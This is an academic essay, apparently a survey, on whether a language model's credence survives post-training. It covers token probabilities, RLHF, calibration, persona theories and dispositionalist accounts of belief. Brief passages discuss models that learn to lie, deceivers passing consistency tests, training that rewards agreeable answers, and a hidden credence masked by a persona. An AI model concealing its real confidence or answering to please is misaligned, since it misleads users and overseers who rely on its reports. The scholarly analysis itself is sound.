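# Dispositional and representational criteria for whether an AI model's credence survives post-training

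## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training often changes how confident the model's answers are. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. If they do, this change raises the question of whether post-training altered what the model believes or only what it expresses.

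Suppose a model's pretraining text is mixed on some factual proposition p, say that a certain medieval bridge had five arches. Before post-training, the model gives p a probability of 0.70. Afterwards, when asked the same question in the same way, it gives 0.89. What happened to the 0.70? The post-training examples may or may not have involved bridges.

### How a model produces a probability

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the steps. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors so that each reflects the tokens around it. *Activations* are the numbers that the layers compute on a given input. They differ from the model's parameters, which training sets and which stay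 the same from one input to the next. The network uses the last layer's output to compute one number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

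The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. $T$ is the *temperature*, a positive number that the user sets. A temperature below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, while one above 1 narrows it, and the tokens approach equal probability as $T$ grows. To write text, a program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

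If "Yes" and "No" are the only answers to the question about p that matter, then at a given temperature their probabilities depend only on the difference between their logits. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 0.85 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70, and a difference of 2.09 gives it 0.89. But lowering the temperature to about 0.41 while the difference stays at 0.85 also gives "Yes" a probability of 0.89, so a change in temperature could produce the whole shift without any training. Keeling and Street treat temperature as a distorting factor for this reason, and suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the value used in training, typically 1. In the invented case the temperature is 1 both times.

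### Pretraining and post-training

During pretraining, the network sees a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the next token. A loss function penalises it more the lower the probability it gave the actual next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The resulting pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably reply to anyone. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with executive orders, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

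Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now questions with good answers. Reward-based training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable. For tasks such as mathematics, a program that checks the answer can supply the reward instead.

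A model that chases reward without limit can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text, so developers often add a penalty for drifting too far. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities for answers $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives the probabilities of a fixed reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert notes that the reference is most often the model after instruction tuning, rather than the pretrained model. If supervised fine-tuning had already moved the 0.70 to 0.80, the penalty would hold the model near 0.80.

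This objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* that, as a consequence, two answers with the same reward keep exactly the odds they had in the reference model. If the rewards differ, the log odds shift by the difference divided by $\beta$. For simplicity, let the pretrained model be the reference. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.70 to 0.89 requires a log-odds shift of 1.24, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 a reward advantage of about 0.12 is enough. The arithmetic is the same whether the advantage comes from p's being true or from human raters' liking for plain affirmative answers.

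Some developers omit the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations include one as of 2026, while Li and colleagues observe that most of the current recipes they cite set $\beta$ to zero. When $\beta$ is zero, nothing in the objective ties the odds between equally rewarded answers to their earlier values.

Confidence can also rise without any new evidence about p. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers sampled from its own distribution, so likely answers come up most often, and rewarding them makes them even more likely. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, describes another mechanism. The model's internal vectors for quite different texts often point in similar directions, so one component of each update raises the probability of the rewarded token in other contexts too. Rewarding "Yes" on unrelated questions could therefore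 make "Yes" more likely on the question about p.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes post-training under a KL penalty as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. It also shows that rewards for partial progress can teach a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. We therefore can't tell from the general description of the method what happened to any particular credence.

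### Credence and calibration

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a proposition. It runs from 0, for certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out one standard way to interpret the number, through betting. Someone with a credence of 0.70 in a proposition p would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if p is true and nothing otherwise.

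Turning a token probability into a credence requires a further rule, and the choice of rule is open to dispute. As Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are language models rational?*, a token probability attaches to a token rather than a proposition, and it estimates how likely that token is to appear in a text.

*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a model states or assigns and how often its answers are right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining encourages calibration. If a model were right on only 60% of those questions, lowering its confidence on them would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. In the paper's tests, pretrained models that answered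 directly were well calibrated, but they no longer were after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning.

Later pressures can have the opposite effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess can never score worse than admitting ignorance, so developers who optimise for such tests may encourage confident guessing.

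Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so it cannot show whether 0.70 or 0.89 was the better figure for p alone. It also does not establish that the figures express a credence, since a system could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street therefore distinguish measuring a model's credence from merely eliciting a useful probability.

### Two accounts of belief

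No theory of belief is universally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges in its discussion of AI systems. Two families of theory matter most for the question about the 0.70.

*Dispositionalism* is the view that to believe p is to have the right pattern of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Someone who believes p tends to assent to it, rely on it when planning, and show surprise if it turns out to be false. On this view, the believer's internal mechanism matters only because it produces these dispositions.

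*Representationalism* is the view that to believe p is to have an internal representation of p that plays a belief's role. The believer must be able to retrieve this representation for reasoning and planning, but it can stay in memory for days without affecting anything the believer says.

These definitions suggest that for a dispositionalist, changed behaviour means a changed credence, so a model that now responds in the ways characteristic of 0.89 has a credence of 0.89, whereas for a representationalist the old credence may remain inside the model, unexpressed. Later sections test whether this contrast holds.

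### What "persists" can mean

Someone who asks whether the 0.70 persists might be asking any of these:

- Does the model still hold the same degree of belief in p?
- Does the same internal state still exist?
- Can someone still recover the old value?

The answers can differ because an internal state could persist after it stops affecting the model's decisions. Activations last only as long as a computation, so the "same state" in a model has to mean something in the parameters, or a pattern of activation that the parameters produce again whenever the question about p comes up. Li and colleagues distinguish whether a network still represents a piece of information from whether its decisions still use it. Information is *erased* if it is no longer readable from the activations, *rerouted* if it remains readable but no longer affects the decision, and *rescaled* if it remains readable and in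 use but accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the activations. If the 0.70 were rerouted, the state would still exist, but that would not settle whether the model still held it as a degree of belief.

A model's internal representations can also change while its outputs stay exactly the same, since Li and colleagues prove that a network can transform its activations at some layer and undo the transformation in later computation. If a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays, a credence of 0.70 could survive a change in how the model encodes it.

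Recovery is the least demanding requirement. For a single proposition it is trivial, because some rule always turns the new credence back into the old one, such as subtracting 0.19 from 0.89 to get 0.70. The claim that credences can be recovered is substantive only if one rule, fixed in advance, returns the old values for many propositions. The rule must also work on the post-trained model alone, since a developer who has kept a copy of the pretrained model can look the number up. Even a successful recovery need not uncover a belief. Hofweber and colleagues give the example of tracks in the snow, which carry information about the animals that passed even though the snow does not know about them.

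### The possible verdicts

Five verdicts on the 0.70 are available:

- **Kept and expressed.** The model's credence is still 0.70 and its conduct still shows this. The measured figure moved for some other reason, such as a new habit of answering "Yes" where the model used to produce "Probably".
- **Kept but masked.** The credence is still 0.70, but something that post-training added stops it from showing. A *mask*, in the philosophical literature, stops a disposition from showing itself without removing it.
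- **Replaced.** The model's credence in p is now 0.89. Traces of the old value may or may not remain.
- **Destroyed.** The old credence has gone and no new one has taken its place. The 0.89 reflects a confident manner and no degree of belief in p.
- **Never there.** The pretrained model had no credence in p. The 0.70 was only a forecast about text.

A researcher who finds the value 0.70 in the post-trained model's activations cannot tell from this alone whether the credence was "kept but masked" or "replaced", because a replaced value can still leave a readable trace.

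Hofweber and colleagues defend the last verdict on the list. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas a pretrained model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. They conclude that pretrained models do not generally have beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new standard of correctness, so on this argument the 0.89 might be a credence even though the 0.70 was not. In 2024, Keeling and Street found it plausible that language models have credences but judged the evidence inconclusive.

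More recent evidence bears on whether it is useful to talk about a model's credence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 different instructions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some instructions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, would predict the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

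Smolin and Wilder leave open what has the belief. It might be the underlying model, a single running instance with its own conversation, or a persona that the model adopts. The choice affects every verdict on the list. If the 0.89 belongs to an assistant persona that post-training created, then the 0.70 was never that persona's credence, even if it was the pretrained model's.

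## From next-token probabilities to a credence

The pretrained model's 0.70 is an estimate of how often "Yes" would come next in text of this kind, and it can be accurate whatever the truth about the bridge. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model could match the token frequencies in text perfectly and still give a false statement a high probability because it is a plausible continuation.

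*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates the gap between next-token probabilities and a credence with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model meant to match text should produce "heads" as often as writers do, which need not be 60%. A model meant to guess the next toss should produce "heads" every time, because that is right on 60% of tosses, while guessing "heads" on a random 60% of tosses and "tails" on the rest is right on only 52%. A model should output 0.60 only when asked for the probability itself.

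Pretraining sets the text-matching task. Reward-based training is closer to the guessing task, because each reward is for a single answer and a model maximizes expected reward by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. If correct answers about the bridge are rewarded, training pushes the probability of "Yes" from 0.70 towards 1, even if the evidence still favors five arches by only 70 to 30. The 0.89 could be the point at which a KL penalty, or the end of training, stopped the increase.

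### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues nevertheless build a credence out of token probabilities. They call their proposal the *Minimal Assent Connection*. Let $q$ be the question "Is it the case that p?" The starting idea is that the more strongly a model believes p, the more probability it will give to an affirmative answer to $q$. The simplest version counts one word:

$$cr(p) = P(\text{Yes} \mid q)$$

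This figure is too low, since a model can also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". A researcher could force the model to answer "yes" or "no", but would then be changing the model or the prompt, and the method would no longer apply to every model as it stands. Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave both alone and add up the probabilities of all assenting replies. If $AS$ is the set of such replies, the assent probability is

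$$as(p) = \sum_{s \in AS} P(s \mid q)$$

A reply of several tokens has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. But $as(p)$ still tends to underestimate the credence, because some probability goes to replies that avoid the question, such as a statement that an AI model cannot address the topic. The next step is therefore a matching sum over the set $DS$ of dissenting replies, such as "no" and "never":

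$$ds(p) = \sum_{s \in DS} P(s \mid q)$$

The credence is the share of assent among the replies that take a side:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

For practical work, they suggest that it may be enough to count only "yes" and "no".

Suppose the pretrained model assigns probability 0.56 to assent, 0.24 to dissent, and 0.20 to evasions, which are replies that do neither. Its credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.625 for assent, 0.075 for dissent, and 0.30 for evasions, so the credence is 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.075), or about 0.89. Most of the rise comes from the drop in dissent, since assent grew only slightly. The last two rows of the table show what would have happened if post-training had only taught the model to evade.

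| Case | Assent | Dissent | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Post-trained model | 0.625 | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Evasions replace assent and dissent in equal proportion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Evasions replace dissent only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Dividing by the sum works as intended when evasion reduces assent and denial by the same proportion, and the credence stays at 0.70 although assent has fallen. When evasion replaces only denials, the credence rises to 0.89 without any increase in assent. Training a model to avoid contradicting users could produce this result without giving the model any information about bridges.

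The formula also leaves out replies about the speaker's own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that p" or "I doubt it". Hofweber and colleagues want to leave open whether a model's expressions of certainty fit its credence, and counting those expressions as part of the credence would partly settle that by definition. The formula doesn't guarantee coherence either, so a model could have a credence of 0.70 that the bridge had five arches and 0.45 that it did not. Hofweber and colleagues would treat that as a fault in the model's rationality, not an objection to the measure.

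They note that the formula measures *revealed* belief, so it does not work for a model that has learned to lie, which in their sense means asserting something contrary to what it believes. Identifying a lie would require a way to establish what the model believes apart from the text it produces, and they leave open whether there is one. This limit matters for the verdict "kept but masked". A model that still had a credence of 0.70 but had learned to answer as if it were surer could give the same probabilities to assent and dissent as a model whose credence had changed, and the formula would then return 0.89 for both.

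### Real states and summaries of choices

The formula yields a number for any model that takes a side at all, so the number does not show that the model has a credence. Keeling and Street make three claims about attributing credences to language models. The semantic claim is that researchers who do this generally mean it literally. The metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, although the evidence is inconclusive. The epistemic claim is that the attributions may be generally false even if the credences exist, because the usual techniques may not track them.

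The meaning of the metaphysical claim depends on what a credence is. *Mentalists* hold that credences are real mental states which, together with an agent's desires, cause its behaviour. *Behaviourists* hold that credences are formal constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. Both can use the betting interpretation of credence, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s. Mentalists can treat the bets as evidence of a mental state, whereas behaviourists hold that a credence involves no further state beyond the pattern of choices.

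The statistician Leonard Savage gave the behaviourist approach its standard form in the 1950s. His theory begins with an agent's preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The preferences must satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Transitivity means that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The sure-thing principle means, roughly, that if an agent would prefer A to B whether or not it rained, the agent must prefer A to B without knowing the weather. Savage proved that if the axioms hold, exactly one credence function represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The accompanying utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes tests in this tradition for AI models. One is a condition on choices between portfolios that holds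 exactly when some credences and some risk-averse utility function could explain those choices.

On the behaviourist view, the change from 0.70 to 0.89 is a change in which bets the model takes. It used to turn down an 80-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge had five arches, and now it buys one. If all its choices have shifted in this way, then on this view the old credence no longer exists. A mentalist can still ask whether the state that caused the earlier choices remains somewhere in the network. Dispositionalism about belief, the subject of the next section, is broader than this kind of behaviourism because it also counts responses other than choices.

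Behaviourist credences require reasonably coherent behaviour, and some models fall well short. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can construct a *Dutch book* against it, a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock and computed the largest profit a Dutch book could guarantee. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to the range that covers both, although the first two figures add up to only 0.7833. Someone who used these probabilities to price three bets, on the small fall, on the small rise and against the wider range, each paying a third of a dollar if won, would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

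The guaranteed profit for each dollar staked averaged 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and about 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the stated probabilities coherent, measured by the probability that has to move furthest. For Mistral Small 3.2, that adjustment averaged about 0.20, slightly more than the shift from 0.70 to 0.89. It makes little sense to ask whether such a model's credence moved by 0.19 when no coherent set of credences fits its forecasts that closely. The question is reasonable for GPT-OSS-120B, although irrelevant details in the prompt could increase even that model's incoherence by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to anything the models believe.

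Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to models are speaking as mentalists. These researchers cite reported confidence and answer frequencies as evidence, which would be odd if by "credences" they meant constructs derived from preferences. They also hope that credences will explain how models process information, which a construct derived from choices could not do.

According to Keeling and Street, the best argument that models have credences in the mentalist sense is that credences would explain what models can do. A model that moves through a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout may have internal states that correspond to degrees of confidence about where things are. Or it may have learned statistical patterns of language that are good enough for the task. Researchers can train probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations,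 to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Credences also come in degrees, and a state that distinguishes true from false may not.

### Three ways to measure a credence

The most direct method is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that a program draws the reply at random from many possible replies, so even if the model has a credence, a particular report would match it only by chance. Letting the model reason step by step before answering doesn't remove the problem. Wagner and Abend still favour explicit reports over token probabilities, because a report is at least about the event.

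*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks such reports against behavior without assuming anything about the model's preferences. Models were given descriptions of patients and asked in one conversation for the probability of a condition, and in another for a decision: diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains all the model's information relevant to the decision, then adding the decision to the report should not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. The test covered GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, each on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decision carried information that the report left out. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6% for the others.

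They also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly moved the wrong way in only one, so the reports are imperfect but informative. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that meets both conditions is indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from a nearly rational agent that really holds the reported belief. They add that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also meet both conditions.

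A different method is to ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, a researcher infers a credence of about 0.95. But the frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature and the threshold for *top-p sampling*, in which the program draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds that threshold. A threshold near zero makes almost any model answer the same way every time. Keeling and Street think that setting both temperature and threshold to 1 avoids the distortion, but they still find no reason to believe that the frequency of an answer reflects confidence in it. The coin example suggests why the two might differ. A person who is 70% sure that the bridge had five arches, and who wants to be right, will answer "five" every time.

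The remaining method uses the output probabilities directly, as the Minimal Assent Connection does. Keeling and Street consider several rules for getting from probabilities of tokens to credences in propositions. They reject one, the normalised bridge principle, that has the same form as $cr(p)$. The formula rightly excludes irrelevant words such as "triangle", but it also excludes "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which express an attitude to the proposition even though they are neither assent nor dissent. Suppose one model gives 0.56 to "Yes", 0.24 to "No" and 0.20 to "Probably", while another gives the same figures to "Yes" and "No" but 0.20 to "Probably not". The formula assigns both a credence of 0.70, although the second looks less confident.

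Hofweber and colleagues have a reason for leaving out words like "probably", but it does not make the two models equally confident. Including these words is also difficult, because a reply of "probably" expresses a degree of confidence and has its own probability of being given. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "probably" and a 70% chance of "Yes" into one number.

Another difficulty is that the output probabilities change when someone rewords the question. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" ask about the same proposition, but a model can give "Yes" a different probability in each case. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the term *extensionality* for the requirement that probabilities attach to events and not vary with how those events are described. Without it, there is no single function from events to numbers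 that could be coherent or incoherent. One could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that this would need its own justification. Smolin and Wilder found that a single hidden number per case predicted highly capable models' responses to many different instructions, which offers some support for the idea that there is a stable value to average towards. A comparison before and after post-training should therefore use many wordings, because training on a chat format could change the response to one wording much more than to another.

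### Whether the pretrained model had a credence to lose

Hofweber and colleagues deny that the 0.70 was a credence. In their view, beliefs are judged by whether they are true, whereas a pretrained model's states are judged only by how well they predict text. They grant for the sake of argument that those states represent the world, but not every representation is a belief. Someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

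Hofweber and colleagues answer the objection that predicting text about the world requires an accurate picture of it. They argue that accuracy is then only a means to prediction, and that a simpler but false picture that led to better predictions would be doing what it is supposed to do. If most guidebooks copy an old error and give the bridge six arches, an internal state that leads the model to write "six" serves pretraining well.

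That answer is open to doubt, because a means to an end can acquire its own standard of correctness. Natural selection favoured accurate perception only so far as it helped animals survive and reproduce. Hofweber and colleagues nonetheless accept that perception may have the function of being accurate, and on that basis allow that a model connected to a camera could have beliefs. If accuracy can be a standard of correctness for perception in animals that evolved to reproduce, it is unclear why it could not be one for the picture of the world in a network that learned to predict. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein concede that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but hold that training is the kind of selective process that some theories require for genuine representation. This does not refute the truth-aim argument, which already grants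 that models have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein find the data inconclusive on whether models also have beliefs and desires.

Adding surveyors' reports to the training text also changes the guidebook case. To predict both kinds of document, a model benefits from tracking how many arches the bridge has as well as how many the guidebooks give it. If its state for the actual number were wrong, it would predict surveyors' reports badly. Even if the standard for that state is just "what surveyors write", this differs from truth only where the surveyors are all mistaken, and human beliefs about distant bridges also depend on what surveyors write.

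The other half of the argument is that rewards for truthful answers can turn a model's internal states into beliefs by making truth part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues think that pretraining might have the same effect if the text is chosen because it is true, not if it merely happens to be true. They also worry that the rewards may be too weakly connected to truth, because human raters reward what they believe to be true. The same rewards also favour answers that are concise or pleasant.

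Another difficulty is that the post-training examples may never have mentioned a bridge. If states acquire their function through selection, then a state that no reward ever affected has kept its old function, and the 0.89 is no more a credence than the 0.70 was. To avoid this conclusion, one would have to say that rewards for truthfulness give a new function to the whole mechanism that answers questions, and so to every state it draws on. That view is possible, but Hofweber and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes for truth to become a state's standard.

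If their argument succeeds, whether a state is a belief depends partly on its history. Two networks with identical parameters could differ in what they believe because only one had been trained for truthfulness. The state behind the 0.70 could also pass through post-training unchanged and become a credence for the first time, in which case "never there" would be the right verdict on the pretrained model's credence. The argument gives a good reason not to equate a token probability with a credence, but a weaker reason to deny that the pretrained model had any credence about the bridge, because that denial depends on the disputed premise that a means to prediction cannot have truth as its standard.

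### Whose credence it is

A pretrained model learns from text by many authors, who disagree with one another. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) conclude that one should not look for the beliefs of the model itself. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor and the underlying model to a *simulator*, which can generate many characters, or *simulacra*. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs of its own, though a simulacrum can appear to have beliefs if the model plays a character that has them.

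Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot normally chooses no object and gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. They say that the model maintains a distribution over characters in the same way, and that each new piece of text narrows it.

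On this picture, the probability of "Yes" is an average over the characters $c$ who might be speaking:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid c)$$

Suppose there are only two possible speakers, a well-informed writer who would say "Yes" with probability 0.90 and a careless one who would say it with probability 0.40. If the pretrained model gives them weights of 0.60 and 0.40, its probability of "Yes" is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. Now suppose post-training teaches the model only that the speaker is almost certainly the well-informed writer, with a weight of 0.98. The probability becomes 0.882 + 0.008 = 0.89. The entire increase comes from the change in weights. Neither writer's confidence has changed, and the original 0.70 was not the confidence of either.

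*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training in similar terms. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many *personas*, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper regards it as risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story. Because post-training also refines the Assistant, it could change the Assistant's own confidence about the bridge as well as its weight. Measuring $P(\text{Yes})$ alone cannot separate the two effects.

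Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the persona has goals. The possibilities range from a model that is an agent playing the Assistant for its own reasons to one that resembles an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals. The answer affects what "kept but masked" can mean. If the model is an agent behind the persona, it might hold the old credence while the Assistant expresses a new one. If it is only an operating system, the hidden credence would have to belong to the Assistant, which would then be understating its own doubts.

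In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes another subject. He thinks users talk to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation, and he credits this entity with *quasi-beliefs*. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain that a system has a quasi-belief whenever attributing the corresponding belief to it helps to explain and predict its behaviour. A conversation with the pretrained model and one with the post-trained model are different threads, so no single subject goes from a credence of 0.70 to one of 0.89. The question would have to change from whether a credence persists to whether new threads start with the same quasi-belief as old ones.

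Someone might object that a character's beliefs are fictional, so its credence can't survive or be lost in any sense that matters. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an alternative in which a model *realises* a persona with genuine mental states rather than merely *playing* one with fictional states. Shanahan's later paper, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), allows that additions such as persistent memory and a longer lifetime could narrow the gap between role play and authenticity. The gap may already be narrow for credences. If the Assistant consistently plans, bets and answers as someone with a credence of 0.89 would, it meets all of a behaviourist's conditions for having that credence.

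There is some experimental evidence on whether changing a model's character also changes what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 personas, including historical figures such as Darwin and Aristotle. They tested false statements that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. A probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character, it identified itself as the persona in 98% of checks, but the statements' scores rose by only 0.05, and the model stood by them only 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on its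 self-descriptions, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the statements 62% of the time.

A model can speak as a new character while its internal signal of truth barely changes, though more extensive training changes both the signal and how readily the model defends what it says. This counts against the idea that each character has its own complete set of internal judgments about what is true, but it does not show that the simulator has beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also began with models that had already been post-trained as assistants, so the signal that barely changed may have been the Assistant's view, still present while the model spoke as Darwin.

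## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to answer as Darwin or Aristotle. It usually gave up the figure's mistaken opinions when challenged, so it had only some of the habits of a believer. Dispositionalists think that a full description of such habits settles what someone believes, with no further fact about an inner state to find. If they are right, the post-trained model's reply to one question about the bridge is only a small part of the evidence on whether its credence moved from 0.70 to 0.89.

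### From Bain to Marcus

David Hume defined belief as a particular vividness of an idea in the mind, which made it a conscious event. *Belief as a Disposition to Act* (Engel, 2005) describes how the psychologist Alexander Bain broke with this kind of view in 1859 by arguing that belief has no meaning apart from action. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce adopted Bain's definition of a belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". For Peirce, a belief is a mostly unconscious habit that consists in what someone would do rather than in anything they have done. He distinguished beliefs from other habits by their effect on what a person imagines doing. A man who believes that fire is dangerous will imagine jumping back when he imagines a fire bursting out beside him, whereas a man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first need not picture this when he imagines getting dressed.

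Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the official doctrine, on which words like "believing" refer to episodes in a private stream of consciousness. He thought this was a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is, when the University is just the way these are organised. One of his examples was the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, quotes Ryle's list of what this belief involves: telling oneself and others that the ice is thin, objecting when someone denies it, drawing consequences, skating warily, shuddering and imagining disasters. Philosophers usually count Ryle as a behaviourist, but Schwitzgebel claims him as a wavering forerunner of his own view because shuddering and imagining are partly matters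 of feeling.

What the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls traditional dispositionalism defines belief by outward behaviour. R. B. Braithwaite defended this view in the 1930s, and Ruth Barcan Marcus did so in 1990. According to Richard's summary in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (2013), Marcus held that people believe a state of affairs obtains if, given their circumstances, wants and needs, they tend to act in ways that would make sense if it did. She rejected the idea that believing is inwardly assenting to a sentence, because animals and children too young to talk also have beliefs. Richard thinks she was right to explain belief partly through behavioural dispositions but wrong to define it by them alone.

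### Two objections to the traditional version

Roderick Chisholm raised the first objection in 1957. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will help. A definition of her belief that lists only umbrella-carrying is therefore wrong about people who like getting wet. Adding "if she wants to stay dry" corrects the definition but reintroduces the mental vocabulary that traditional dispositionalists hoped to avoid.

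The same problem arises for language models. If post-training strengthened a model's tendency to please users, the model could answer "Yes" more firmly even though its credence stayed at 0.70.

One way to avoid the circle is a *Ramsey sentence*, which replaces each mental term with a variable. For example, "there are states x and y such that dark clouds tend to cause x, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-carrying". A complete theory of the mind in this form would define all mental states at once, in terms of only physical causes and behaviour. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, already use this device. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can use it too if the variables may stand for the causal bases of dispositions. But this puts inner causes back into the definition.

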